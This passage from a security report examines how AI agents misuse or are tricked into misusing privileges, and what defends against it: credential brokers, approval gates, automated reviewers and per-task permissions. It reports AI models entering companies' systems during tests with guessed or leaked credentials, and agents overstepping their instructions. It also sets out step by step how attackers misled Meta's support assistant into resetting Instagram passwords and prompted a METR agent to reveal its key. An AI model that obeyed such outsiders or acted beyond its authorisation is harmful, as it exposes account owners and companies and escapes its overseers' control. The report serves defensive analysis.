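Tests of other companies' models had similar results. In 2026 tests, Google's Gemini got into three companies, two through credentials left in public code and one by guessing a password. According to Delinea, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had entered three organisations' production systems during misconfigured tests, using techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Narrower rights would have limited what Gemini could do once inside, but cancelling the two published credentials would have kept it out of those two companies.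 The remedy for the guessed password depends on whether the account belonged to a person or a program.

Such credentials often remain valid for years. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the secrets that were valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company sells tools for finding exposed secrets, so it benefits if customers are worried, and its figure doesn't show how many of the secrets belonged to privileged accounts. But the figure is consistent with the Snowflake thefts, in which years-old passwords still worked.

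If owners cancelled their secrets at a steady rate, 64% survival over three to four years would mean they cancelled only 11% to 14% of the remaining secrets each year. Half would still work after roughly five or six years. An agent that searches old public code therefore has a good chance of finding a secret that still works, and it can check thousands of candidates with little effort.

The company that issued a token is often better placed to cancel it than the user who leaked it, because the company can recognise and search for its own tokens, while the user may never learn of the leak. In the Hugging Face case, the 14 tokens were in a public dataset hosted by the company that had issued them.

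## Privileged agents that obeyed outsiders: Meta's support assistant and METR's leaked key

OpenAI's agents stole the credentials of Hugging Face's programs, but outsiders can sometimes get a program to use its own rights for them. A program misused this way is called a confused deputy, and the problem is much older than language models. In the spring of 2026, outsiders took over as many as 20,000 Instagram accounts with the help of Meta's AI support assistant. At METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, an outsider got an agent to reveal a key and used it to spend about $600,000 worth of credits.

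### Hardy's compiler

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. He calls it "a nearly true story" because he changed some inessential details. It involved a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run:

1. Users could give the compiler the name of a file, and it would write debugging information there.
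2. Tymshare changed the compiler to collect statistics about its use. To let it save them, the company gave it the right to write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
4. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging information.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler had the right to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

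The operating system correctly identified the compiler and applied its rule. The user presumably had no right to change the billing file, but the system didn't check his rights.

Hardy explains why the compiler couldn't easily protect the billing file. It couldn't block all writes to its own directory, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and a programmer would have to update the list of blocked names whenever someone added another.

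He traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler needed its own authority to save the statistics, but it should have used only the user's authority to write the debugging information. It had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, much like Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user who has no right to change the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file and no longer needs rights to the whole directory. Hardy's company had developed an operating system based on capabilities,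 so he wasn't neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on his product.

### Why language models are easy to misdirect

Hardy's compiler at least kept instructions apart from data. It used the file name only as a file name, whatever the user typed. A well-written database program does the same with a customer's name by sending it separately from the command, so the database can't run the name as a command.

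A language model has no such separation. The owner's instructions, the user's message and any document the agent opens all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model generates its next action from the whole sequence. Developers usually mark where each part came from, and they train models to prioritize the owner's instructions. This makes a model less likely to follow an outsider's instructions but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

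Suppose a company's agent processes supplier invoices and can change the bank details for payments. An honest supplier may write that it has moved to a new bank, and a fraudster can send the same message. The agent has to act on some of what it reads to be useful, so the company can't tell it to ignore every request in an invoice. Even a model that always identified outside text correctly would need to check whether the sender had the authority to change the details.

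Ordinary software outside the model also has to decide whose authority applies, because text that misleads the model about the action can mislead it about the authority too.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta announced it was extending its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts*. The assistant was meant to help people locked out of their accounts. Users whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human employee.

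At the end of May, a video that claimed to show how to misuse the assistant spread on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, and 404 Media describe the method in similar terms:

1. The attacker connected through a VPN, so that he seemed to be near the account owner's home, and started a password reset.
2. He opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to attach a new email address to the account.
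3. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
4. He entered the code, set a new password and logged in.

TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in a video of the method had received the code (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot into granting access*). But the code proved only that the attacker could read mail at an address he had just supplied.

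Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives a slightly different version that doesn't mention attaching an address. It says the system sent a password reset link to whatever address the requester gave, because a bug kept it from checking whether that address belonged to the account, a check also missing in the other version.

Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). That is about 450 accounts a day. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. Internal documents put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, of which 20,000 were breached, according to Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000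 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). The remaining 14,000 may be accounts where an attacker got a reset but couldn't log in, though the article doesn't say so. The attackers changed the user name on more than 3,500 accounts. Their main motive seems to have been to sell short user names, which fetch high prices.

Meta's start date may be too late. Koebler (2026) reported in 404 Media that a Telegram account had posted about the method at the end of March. If the method already worked then, the official count may leave out the earliest victims.

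### Accounts with MFA

Reports conflict on whether the attackers took over accounts with MFA. Meta's letter says that after a reset the attacker could log in if the owner had not turned on MFA. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video said their method failed against every account with MFA. Meta had a reason to understate the damage and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate it, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that MFA stopped the takeovers. A correction of 10 June to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take over Instagram accounts* (2026) also says that accounts with MFA received password resets but nobody broke into them.

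However, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed a UI button* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, who researches app features and used to work for Meta, said she had lost a second account despite MFA, after Meta had announced a fix. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) adds that attackers apparently used fake videos of account owners to get past enhanced security. The enhanced security may have been an identity check during account recovery rather than MFA at login.

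Meta's total of 20,225 accounts doesn't show whether the method also worked on accounts with MFA, because the company counted only accounts without it. Most likely, MFA stopped this method and Wong lost her second account in some other way. She could see that the account was gone but not necessarily how it was lost. Meta could resolve the matter by publishing how many accounts with MFA had a reset through the assistant followed by a login from a new device.

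MFA helped because the reset replaced only the password. Storm-2949, by contrast, also removed its victims' phone numbers and authenticator apps. People who lose their phones need help removing the lost second factor, and if Meta had let the assistant do that on request, MFA would have given little protection.

### Where Meta should have checked

Authenticating the assistant more strictly would not have prevented any of the takeovers. The recovery system received the requests from Meta's own assistant, which was allowed to start password resets, and a workload identity would only have confirmed where they came from. Tymshare's operating system had also correctly identified the program it was running.

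Reducing the assistant's rights would also have been difficult. An assistant for locked-out users has to be able to reset any user's password, and an attacker needs only one reset at a time. Just-in-time access could have limited the assistant to the account being discussed, but the attacker chose that account. Preventing the attack required checking who was in the chat and whether the account was theirs.

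| Check at a password reset | What it establishes | Effect on this method |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the assistant | The request comes from Meta's tool | None |
| Compare locations | The requester seems to be near the owner's home | Little, since a VPN can imitate it |
| Send a code to the new address | The requester can read mail there | None |
| Compare the new address with the one on file | The link goes to the owner's mailbox | Stops it, unless the attacker controls that mailbox |
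| Require MFA at login | The person logging in has the second proof | Stops the login but not the reset |

Meta plans to compare the addresses before any reset begins, using ordinary code whose result doesn't depend on the conversation. This makes recovery harder for honest users who have also lost their old email account. For them, Meta could accept a device the owner has used before, or send a warning to the old address and wait a few days for an objection. The wait would do little to protect an abandoned account like the Obama White House's, which had been unused since 2017 when hackers defaced it that weekend.

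Meta and its critics disagree about how much the assistant was to blame. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told the New York Times that internal checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Meta is right that the missing check belonged outside the assistant, because a human employee with the same tool could also have sent the link to the wrong person. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that people trick human support staff in the same way.

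But Meta chose to connect the recovery system to an assistant that anyone could use. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection, the usual name for planting instructions in a model's input, because Meta had built the chatbot to take users through the entire recovery process. A human employee might have become suspicious after the fifth request for a valuable username. Hardy observed that the compiler's code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler a new right. Something similar may have happened at Meta, which hasn't said whether the faulty code predates the assistant.

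Meta says it removed the faulty code and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the problem. According to Android Authority, Telegram users claimed that Meta had only removed the support button from the app and that their scripts could still reach the assistant. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but removing only the button would be a poor fix because the assistant would keep the same privileges.

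### How METR lost a key

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, with a web page to control them. The page was open to the internet but required a Google login. METR (2026) gives this account of what went wrong:

1. The researcher had the page's code written largely by AI. It contained a flaw that silently turned off the login, which left the page open to anyone for several days.
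2. An attacker found it. METR suspects that he searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.
3. He prompted one of the agents to reveal the key it used to call its language model.
4. He added a login key of his own to the server, so that he could come back.
5. He used the stolen model key for three weeks.

The key gave access to publicly available models. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models behind separate barriers, and this researcher had none of those credentials. METR and Calif, its security consultants, found no sign that the attacker got anything beyond the one key. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't lose the $600,000 in cash. Several AI companies saw the account of the incident before publication and obtained minor wording changes.

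For three weeks, METR didn't notice nearly $29,000 of use a day. METR often runs large tests, and its staff were used to seeing odd error messages about usage limits. Its dashboard didn't show all users when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding those limits. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key.

MFA on the Google login could not help once the page stopped requiring a login. An expiry date on the key would have helped against someone who had only the key, but this attacker also had a way back into the server and might have taken the next key. A vault would have kept the key out of the server's files, but if the vault had released it to the agent, the agent could still have revealed it.

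The METR leak was harder to stop than the attack at Meta because the attacker obtained the key itself. After using the agent once, he could use the key from anywhere until METR replaced it, even if METR shut down the server. Instagram's attackers never obtained the assistant's own credential, so they needed the assistant for every takeover, and Meta could stop them by disabling it.

METR replaced every credential on the server and now reviews applications before researchers make them public. It has also added spending alerts where it can and shortened the lifetime of its credentials.

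### How a credential broker works

A credential broker would have kept METR's key away from the agent altogether, because it makes the authenticated calls itself. In METR's case, a call could have gone like this:

1. The agent sends the broker the name of an action, such as "query model", and the text for the model. It sends no key because it has none.
2. The broker confirms which agent is calling, ideally through a workload identity.
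3. It checks its policy, which may specify the models this agent can use, how much it can spend and at what hours.
4. If the policy allows the call, the broker adds the key and sends the request to the model provider.
5. It records the call and returns only the model's answer to the agent.

An outsider could still have persuaded the agent to print everything it had, but the key would not have been there.

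| Situation | Vault gives the agent the key | Broker makes the call |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets the agent to reveal its secrets | He gets the key | He gets no provider key |
| The company shuts the agent down | A stolen key works until it expires or someone replaces it | The outsider can't make further calls |
| The provider offers no spending limit | Spending has no limit | The broker can set its own |
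| An intruder controls the agent's server | He can read the key | He can send requests as the agent while he controls the server |

A broker could also have enforced the spending limit that the provider didn't offer. If it had refused this agent's calls once they reached $500 each day, the attacker could have used at most $10,500 in three weeks, under 2% of the amount actually used. METR's large tests need much higher limits, but a broker can set a separate limit for each agent.

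The same approach works for actions. A broker could have held PocketOS's Railway token and let the agent only add and remove domains. The agent then could not have deleted the volume unless it found another copy of the token in a file.

These benefits depend on how engineers build the broker. If it runs on the agent's server under the same account, an agent that can run commands may be able to read the key from the broker's memory or settings. If it attaches the key to requests to any web address, an outsider can collect the key by having the agent send a request to the outsider's server. The broker should therefore use each secret only with the service it belongs to. It also has to block actions that create new keys, since the service would return the new key to the agent as an ordinary result.

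Defining each action separately takes work, so an engineer in a hurry may add a single action that forwards any request to the service. The agent still can't see the key, but it can then do everything the key allows. The broker also holds many secrets in one place, so breaking into it can do as much damage as breaking into a vault.

### What a broker cannot prevent

A broker doesn't protect against an agent that someone has misled into requesting a permitted action. Suppose Meta had put one between its assistant and the recovery system. The assistant would have requested a reset link for the account, to be sent to the attacker's address. The broker would have authenticated the assistant, checked that it was allowed to request resets, added the credential, recorded the request accurately and passed it on, and the attacker would have received the link.

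To stop this, the broker or the service behind it has to check the requester's authority as well as the agent's. A bank could do this for an assistant that shows customers their transactions. The customer logs in before the chat begins, and the bank's software attaches her identity to every request the assistant makes. The assistant can request "this customer's transactions" but cannot specify another customer, so she sees only her own account whatever she types. This is close to Hardy's capability, because her login both identifies the account and authorizes the assistant to read it.

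However, requiring both parties to have the rights for every action would be too strict. Tymshare's users should not have been able to write to the statistics file, but the compiler had to write to it each time they ran it. The bank's assistant may similarly need to add to an internal log that customers can't touch. The bank therefore has to decide for each action whether to apply the customer's rights or the assistant's.

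It is simpler to remove rights that a public-facing program doesn't need. In May 2026, an independent researcher reported a bug in METR's public page for viewing test results that could have let visitors read unpublished data. METR found no sign that attackers had used it. METR now runs its public services in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a faulty public program has no internal data to reveal.

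Checking the requester also doesn't help if the requester is honest and the misleading text comes from somebody else. An executive might have an agent that reads her email and answers routine messages. If an incoming message gets the agent to send a confidential contract to a stranger, the broker allows it because the agent is permitted to send email and the executive is permitted to share the contract. The broker could hold every message to an address she has never written to, but then someone has to review each one.

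## Approval by a second party: the Stryker device wipe and coding agents

A company can require a person to approve an agent's emails to strangers or an administrator's most destructive commands. In March 2026 an attacker disrupted Stryker, a US maker of medical devices, reportedly by using the company's own management software to wipe tens of thousands of devices. US officials then advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for such commands. Coding agents already asked their users for permission similarly, and their developers have published data on how carefully people answer.

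### What happened at Stryker

Many companies manage employees' computers and phones with Microsoft Intune. Administrators can use it to install software, change security settings or remotely wipe a lost phone. The wipe command also works on devices that aren't lost, so an attacker with the right administrator role can erase them without using destructive malware.

Stryker disclosed the attack on 11 March. According to its *Customer Updates* (2026), the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and shipping delays postponed some operations to fit personalised implants. The company said its medical products remained safe to use. *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026) reported on 10 April that the company was running normally again. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Stryker later said the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings.

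Stryker first said that it had found no malware and that the attack was confined to its internal Microsoft environment. It corrected both statements in its *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 23 March, disclosing that the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands and hide his activity, and that the disruption went beyond the Microsoft environment. Early reports that the attack involved no malware are therefore out of date.

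Stryker has not explained how the attacker wiped the devices. CISA (2026) named the company in an alert on 18 March about attackers who misuse legitimate device management software, and both Stryker and Microsoft contributed to it. The details come from an unnamed source who, according to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, told the news site BleepingComputer that the attacker took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator account and wiped almost 80,000 devices within hours. Handala, a pro-Iranian group that claimed the attack, gave a much higher number.

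| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| An attack on 11 March disrupted the company worldwide | Stryker |
| The attacker used a malicious file to hide his activity | Stryker |
| The attack affected Entra ID, servers and workstations | Unit 42, the security consultants Stryker hired |
| The attack involved device management software | CISA, without details |
| The attacker created a new Global Administrator account | BleepingComputer's unnamed source |
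| He wiped almost 80,000 devices through Intune | The same unnamed source |
| The attack wiped over 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices | Handala |
| Handala stole 50 terabytes of data | Handala; investigators found no evidence of it, according to TechRadar |

The two device counts may not measure the same thing, since Handala included servers and the unnamed source counted devices wiped through Intune. The lower figure is more believable because Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate. But that figure comes from one anonymous person, and Stryker has not published a count.

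An Intune Administrator normally can't appoint a Global Administrator, so if TechRadar's description is correct, the stolen account probably had another role as well.

Nobody has published how the attacker got in. CISA recommends phishing-resistant MFA in its alert but doesn't say whether Stryker's administrators lacked it, so the attack can't be counted as a case of missing MFA.

### How the approval gate works

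CISA's alert also recommends least privilege for administrator roles, including limits on which devices each role can affect. With such limits, an administrator for one factory could not wipe the laptops at another. These limits would have helped against an attacker who stayed within the stolen role, but not against one who used a new Global Administrator account.

CISA therefore also advises companies to turn on Multi Admin Approval, an approval gate in Intune. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes how it handles a request such as a device wipe:

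1. An administrator orders the wipe in the usual way and enters a reason.
2. Intune holds the order and lists it for the approvers.
3. A member of the approver group reads the request and approves or rejects it.
4. If the request is approved, the first administrator selects "Complete", and Intune carries out the wipe.

A request that nobody takes further expires after three days. Microsoft previously allowed 30.

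The approval requirement can cover wiping, retiring and deleting devices, as well as app deployments, scripts for Windows computers, device settings, and changes to administrator roles or to the approval policies themselves. A company has to create a policy for each type it wants to protect. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* quotes Microsoft's advice to start with role management, device wipes and script deployment.

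An approver must belong to the group named in the policy and have permission to read the kind of item in question. The group must also hold an Intune role. Nobody, not even a Global Administrator, can approve their own request.

Getting a second party's approval takes time. Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, so Microsoft advises administrators with an urgent request to contact an approver directly. The delay can matter when a company wants to wipe an employee's stolen phone before the thief reads her email. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* lists delay among the risks and warns that choosing the wrong accounts as approvers can let unauthorised scripts through.

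### When one administrator can create the second

Intune checks that a different account approves the request, but it can't verify that a different person controls that account. An administrator who can create users and add them to the approver group can therefore approve his own wipe request from an account he has just created. He could also reset an approver's password and use that account.

The Stryker attacker might have been able to exploit this weakness. If the unnamed source is right, he had already created one Global Administrator account, and he could presumably have created another and made it an approver. Requiring a second person's approval would not have reliably stopped him, but it would have added steps and left more traces in the logs, which someone might have noticed.

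Separation of privilege only helps if an attacker has to compromise two people. An attacker who compromises one administrator can bypass it if that administrator can create a second administrator account.

Companies can fix this by separating the right to request dangerous actions from the right to choose approvers. They could require existing approvers to confirm each new one, and count a new approver's decisions only after a day's wait. The wipe ran from 5:00 to 8:00 a.m. UTC, according to Fixed Intel, which relays BleepingComputer's report, so under a one-day wait an approver account created that morning could not have approved it.

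Those hours were 1:00 to 4:00 a.m. at Stryker's Michigan headquarters. An approval gate is useful against a night-time attack because a request stays blocked if everyone is asleep, whereas an alert has no effect until somebody reads it.

The people who can delete an approval policy need as much protection as the approvers. Microsoft warns that a policy on role changes can lock a company out, because it may block the role assignment that approvers need before they can approve anything. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the policy, assign the roles and recreate the policy. A company needs this way out, but it should also require approval for policy changes and raise an alert whenever somebody deletes a policy.

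The approval requirement also covers only commands sent through Intune. Unit 42 listed servers among the affected systems, and an attacker with administrator rights on a server can delete its data without using Intune.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents apply the same idea on a much smaller scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and asks for approval before acting outside those limits. The agent makes the request, and the user who gave it the task is the second party.

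An Intune approver might see a few requests a week, while a programmer using a coding agent may see dozens in an afternoon, most of them for harmless commands. She also wants the agent to finish her task, and refusing a request can delay it. After a while she may click "approve" without reading, a habit developers call approval fatigue.

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

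These rates don't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Users can judge a plan from what they know about their own project, which they often can't do with a string of shell commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

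The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so programmers may do better on real projects. Low stakes explain the drop within a session less easily. That drop fits approval fatigue well, although testers who clicked faster may also have reached 50 prompts more often.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. A user who clicks "don't ask again" turns one approval into a standing privilege. Prompting too often can therefore leave the agent with more rights than a well-chosen fixed limit would.

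### Illustration: 400 privileged calls a day

Suppose a company's agents make 400 privileged calls a day, and one employee has to approve each of them. If she spends 30 seconds on each call, approvals take 3 hours and 20 minutes, over 40% of an eight-hour day. Even 30 seconds is not long to work out what a command will do to a live database.

| Arrangement | Calls she reviews | Time per call | Total |
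|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews everything | 400 | 30 seconds | 3 h 20 min |
| She hurries | 400 | 5 seconds | 33 min |
| She reviews only the most serious calls | 10 | 5 minutes | 50 min |

The second arrangement is roughly what approval fatigue produces. The third takes only 17 minutes longer and gives her time to look up what a volume contains or phone the person who wants it deleted. But somebody has to decide in advance which ten calls are serious, and something else has to handle the other 390.

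### Automated reviewers

Both developers now offer a second model as the reviewer. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that also receives the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

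If the reviewer refuses, the agent is told why and has to find a safer method or ask the user. After several refusals in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action, and Codex stops its current work.

The case for a separate reviewer resembles the old principle of separation of privilege. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish and only judges the request.

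The developers report these results:

- In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.
- In the later experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers.
- OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of real requests and refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped.
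- Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with the automated reviewer than with manual approval.

The first result is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed nine (17%). The true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The companies used different test cases, so the figures don't show whose reviewer is better. Both companies were also testing products they sell.

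In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding a tired person to an automated reviewer gains very little, since also asking the testers about every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to just under 90%.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

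In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its first tests, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. People make this mistake too, and a vague approval makes it more likely.

### Which actions need a human decision

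Whether a review is worth a person's time depends on how much harm would remain after everything repairable had been repaired. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad and a human reviewer catches half of the bad ones. If a bad request spoils a test file that takes $10 of work to restore, each review saves half a cent on average. If it wipes 80,000 devices that cost $50 each to set up again, the damage is $4 million and each review saves an average of $2,000. These figures are invented, but the gap is so wide that more accurate ones probably wouldn't change which review saves more.

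An *irreversible* action deserves a human decision because nobody can correct a mistake later. Deleting confidential data is irreversible, and so is sending it to an outsider, since the company can't take it back. An action with *wide reach* also deserves a human decision because it can repeat one mistake on thousands of machines or customers before anyone can react.

The third kind is *granting rights*. A new administrator can take actions that never reach the reviewer, so the possible damage from an appointment includes everything the new rights allow. This risk is easy to underestimate because the appointment itself destroys nothing and a colleague can reverse it in a minute.

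| Action | Can it be undone? | Reach | Suggested decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file whose old versions are saved | Yes | One project | None needed |
| Restart a test server | Yes | One server | Automated review |
| Wipe one lost phone | No | One device | One administrator with a narrow role |
| Wipe all laptops in a country | No | Thousands of devices | A second person |
| Run a script on every Windows computer | Depends on the script | Thousands of devices | A second person |
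| Add a member to the approver group | Yes, if noticed in time | Every later request | A second person whom the requester can't appoint |

An irreversible action doesn't always need a second person's approval. Wiping a lost phone affects only one device, and delaying the wipe carries its own risk. A company could require approval only after its administrators had together wiped five devices that day. In Intune, however, once a company turns on approval for device actions, every wipe needs it, even that of a single phone.

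The three types of request that Microsoft suggests protecting first fit this classification well. A wipe cannot be undone, a script can run on every computer, and role management grants rights.

### What a sound approval looks like

An approver can only take responsibility for what she sees. If she sees only "storage clean-up, ticket 4471", she won't know that she is approving the deletion of the customer database. She needs to see the exact action, its target, and facts taken directly from the target system, such as the volume's name, its size and when a customer last used it. The requester's reason is useful background, but an attacker or a confused agent can write a plausible one.

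The approval should be valid only once. Codex applies this rule when a user overrides a refusal by its automated reviewer. The override covers one retry of the exact action that was refused, and the reviewer still checks the retry.

It should also expire, because the facts may change. A volume that was empty on Monday may hold live data by Thursday. Three days is a reasonable wait for a change to a settings policy but long for a wipe. An hour would usually be enough if the approver gets a notification.

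Finally, the target system has to enforce the approval. A permission prompt in a coding tool covers only actions that pass through that tool, so another program with a token for the same hosting account can delete the same volume without a prompt. If Railway itself had required approval for deletions, PocketOS's agent would have had to wait regardless of which token it found. Intune does this by holding a protected change for approval regardless of which company account requests it.

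A deletion with all four properties could work like this:

1. The agent asks the hosting company to delete volume 812.
2. The hosting company looks up the volume and creates a record with the action, the volume's details, the requester and an expiry time.
3. It shows this record to an approver, who logs in separately from the agent.
4. She approves with a hardware key, which signs a challenge tied to that record.
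5. The hosting company checks the signature, confirms that the record is unused and unexpired and that the request still matches it, and deletes the volume.

If the agent changes the number to 813 after the approval, the request no longer matches the record and the hosting company refuses it. The approver can still make a mistake, but nobody can use her approval for a different request. The hardware key requires her touch, so an agent with access to her computer can't approve in her name, provided she checks the record on a screen the agent can't alter.

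### Agents as approvers

An automated reviewer that can release a held action has a power that Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls gatekeeping. An agent with no access to a company's payroll data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. Parisel argues that an ordinary permission review can miss this power because it covers only what each account can reach directly.

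Part of Parisel's argument is familiar, since an account that can grant rights to others is privileged by definition. His more original point is about combinations of agents. He treats two agents as linked if their combined reach exceeds a threshold the company has set and either they can communicate directly or one can write something the other reads. He then assesses each agent by its own permissions and by everything the agents it can influence are able to do.

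If one agent writes access requests and another approves them after reading the same ticket, Parisel considers the two agents linked, even though the company nominally has an independent approver. A security team should ask whether a single misleading ticket could sway both.

Parisel does not test whether such combinations cause harm in practice, and he describes the method as a conservative screen. In a company whose agents all share a messaging system, the method might link nearly everything to everything else, depending on the threshold. An approver is arguably less dangerous than an account with direct access, because it can't start anything by itself, and Parisel's scoring allows for this by ranking gatekeeping lower. But the difference disappears if the same party controls both the requester and the approver.

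Microsoft's *Change Review Agent* gathers information about Multi Admin Approval requests, including signs that the requester's account is at risk and the history of similar requests. An administrator starts the agent, and it runs under an administrator's identity. This information could help an approver who would otherwise see little more than the requester's typed reason. But if she accepted the agent's assessment nearly every time, the agent would in effect be making the decision, and the log would record only her approval.

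An agent that can approve requests should therefore have its own account, so that the log shows which decisions it made. It should not be able to change the approval policy or the list of approvers. The administrator who runs the agent should not be able to use it to approve her own requests, because she would then control both accounts, much as she would if she created a second approver account.

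### Human approval or automated review

Automated review works best on a long stream of mostly harmless requests. It returns a decision within seconds at any hour, and in Anthropic's experiment its block rate did not change with session length. A programmer who has turned off approval prompts catches no dangerous actions, so a reviewer that misses one in nine is a large improvement.

Human approval works best when requests are rare and the approver knows the business. An administrator at Stryker could have questioned a request to wipe tens of thousands of working devices in the middle of the night without understanding any code. She could have phoned the requester, and she would have been accountable for her decision. A human approver is also less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent than another language model with similar training.

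The published miss rates support using human and automated review for different actions. If one in 2,000 of the 400 daily calls in the illustration is dangerous, there would be 73 dangerous calls a year. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the human reviewer would miss about 63 of them and the automated reviewer about eight. Eight misses would be a nuisance if each spoiled a test file, but a single miss that wiped every laptop would be a disaster, so automated review isn't enough for the most serious actions.

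Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that automated review doesn't guarantee security. For the most serious actions, a company can use both human and automated review, with the automated reviewer rejecting obvious mistakes before they reach a person. Narrower rights are still needed, because they can prevent an agent from deleting a volume without relying on a reviewer to stop it.

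Nobody seems to have measured how well human approval works under good conditions, which weakens the argument for it. The 13.6% comes from testers who saw a stream of routine prompts, and an administrator who gets two clearly described requests a month may do much better. A company could find out by occasionally sending its approvers a test request they should refuse, after making sure the target system would not carry it out.

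## Permissions issued for one task: designs and tests

Reviewers have less to catch if an agent never receives rights its task doesn't need. Just-in-time access similarly limits administrators, who activate a role for an hour or two and then lose it. For agents, engineers can go further and issue a permission for a single task or even a single call. A program can make repeated requests with almost no effort, and an agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can compare each request with the task.

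In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which permissions are issued for one task. They based it on a review of 89 sources and did not build it. Their worked example is booking a flight, but restarting a production server is a harder case because it needs administrator rights.

### One server restart, step by step

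An engineer called Ana notices that her company's web shop has stopped responding and asks an operations agent to restart the server web-07. Under this design, the request would go as follows:

1. The agent proves its starting identity, ideally a workload identity. This identity only lets it ask for permissions.
2. It proposes an exact call, "restart web-07", and attaches Ana's name and the task she gave it.
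3. A policy service outside the model checks whether Ana may restart this server, whether the company lets agents do so, and whether the call fits the task.
4. If all three checks succeed, the service issues a credential that permits this one operation on this one server for a few minutes.
5. The agent sends the call with the credential. The platform that runs web-07 checks that they match and restarts the server.
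6. The system logs the request, the decision and the result, and cancels the credential.

The model only proposes an action. If it misinterprets Ana and proposes deleting web-07, the policy service should reject the proposal in step 3. If it gets the restart credential and then tries to delete the server, the platform rejects the attempt in step 5.

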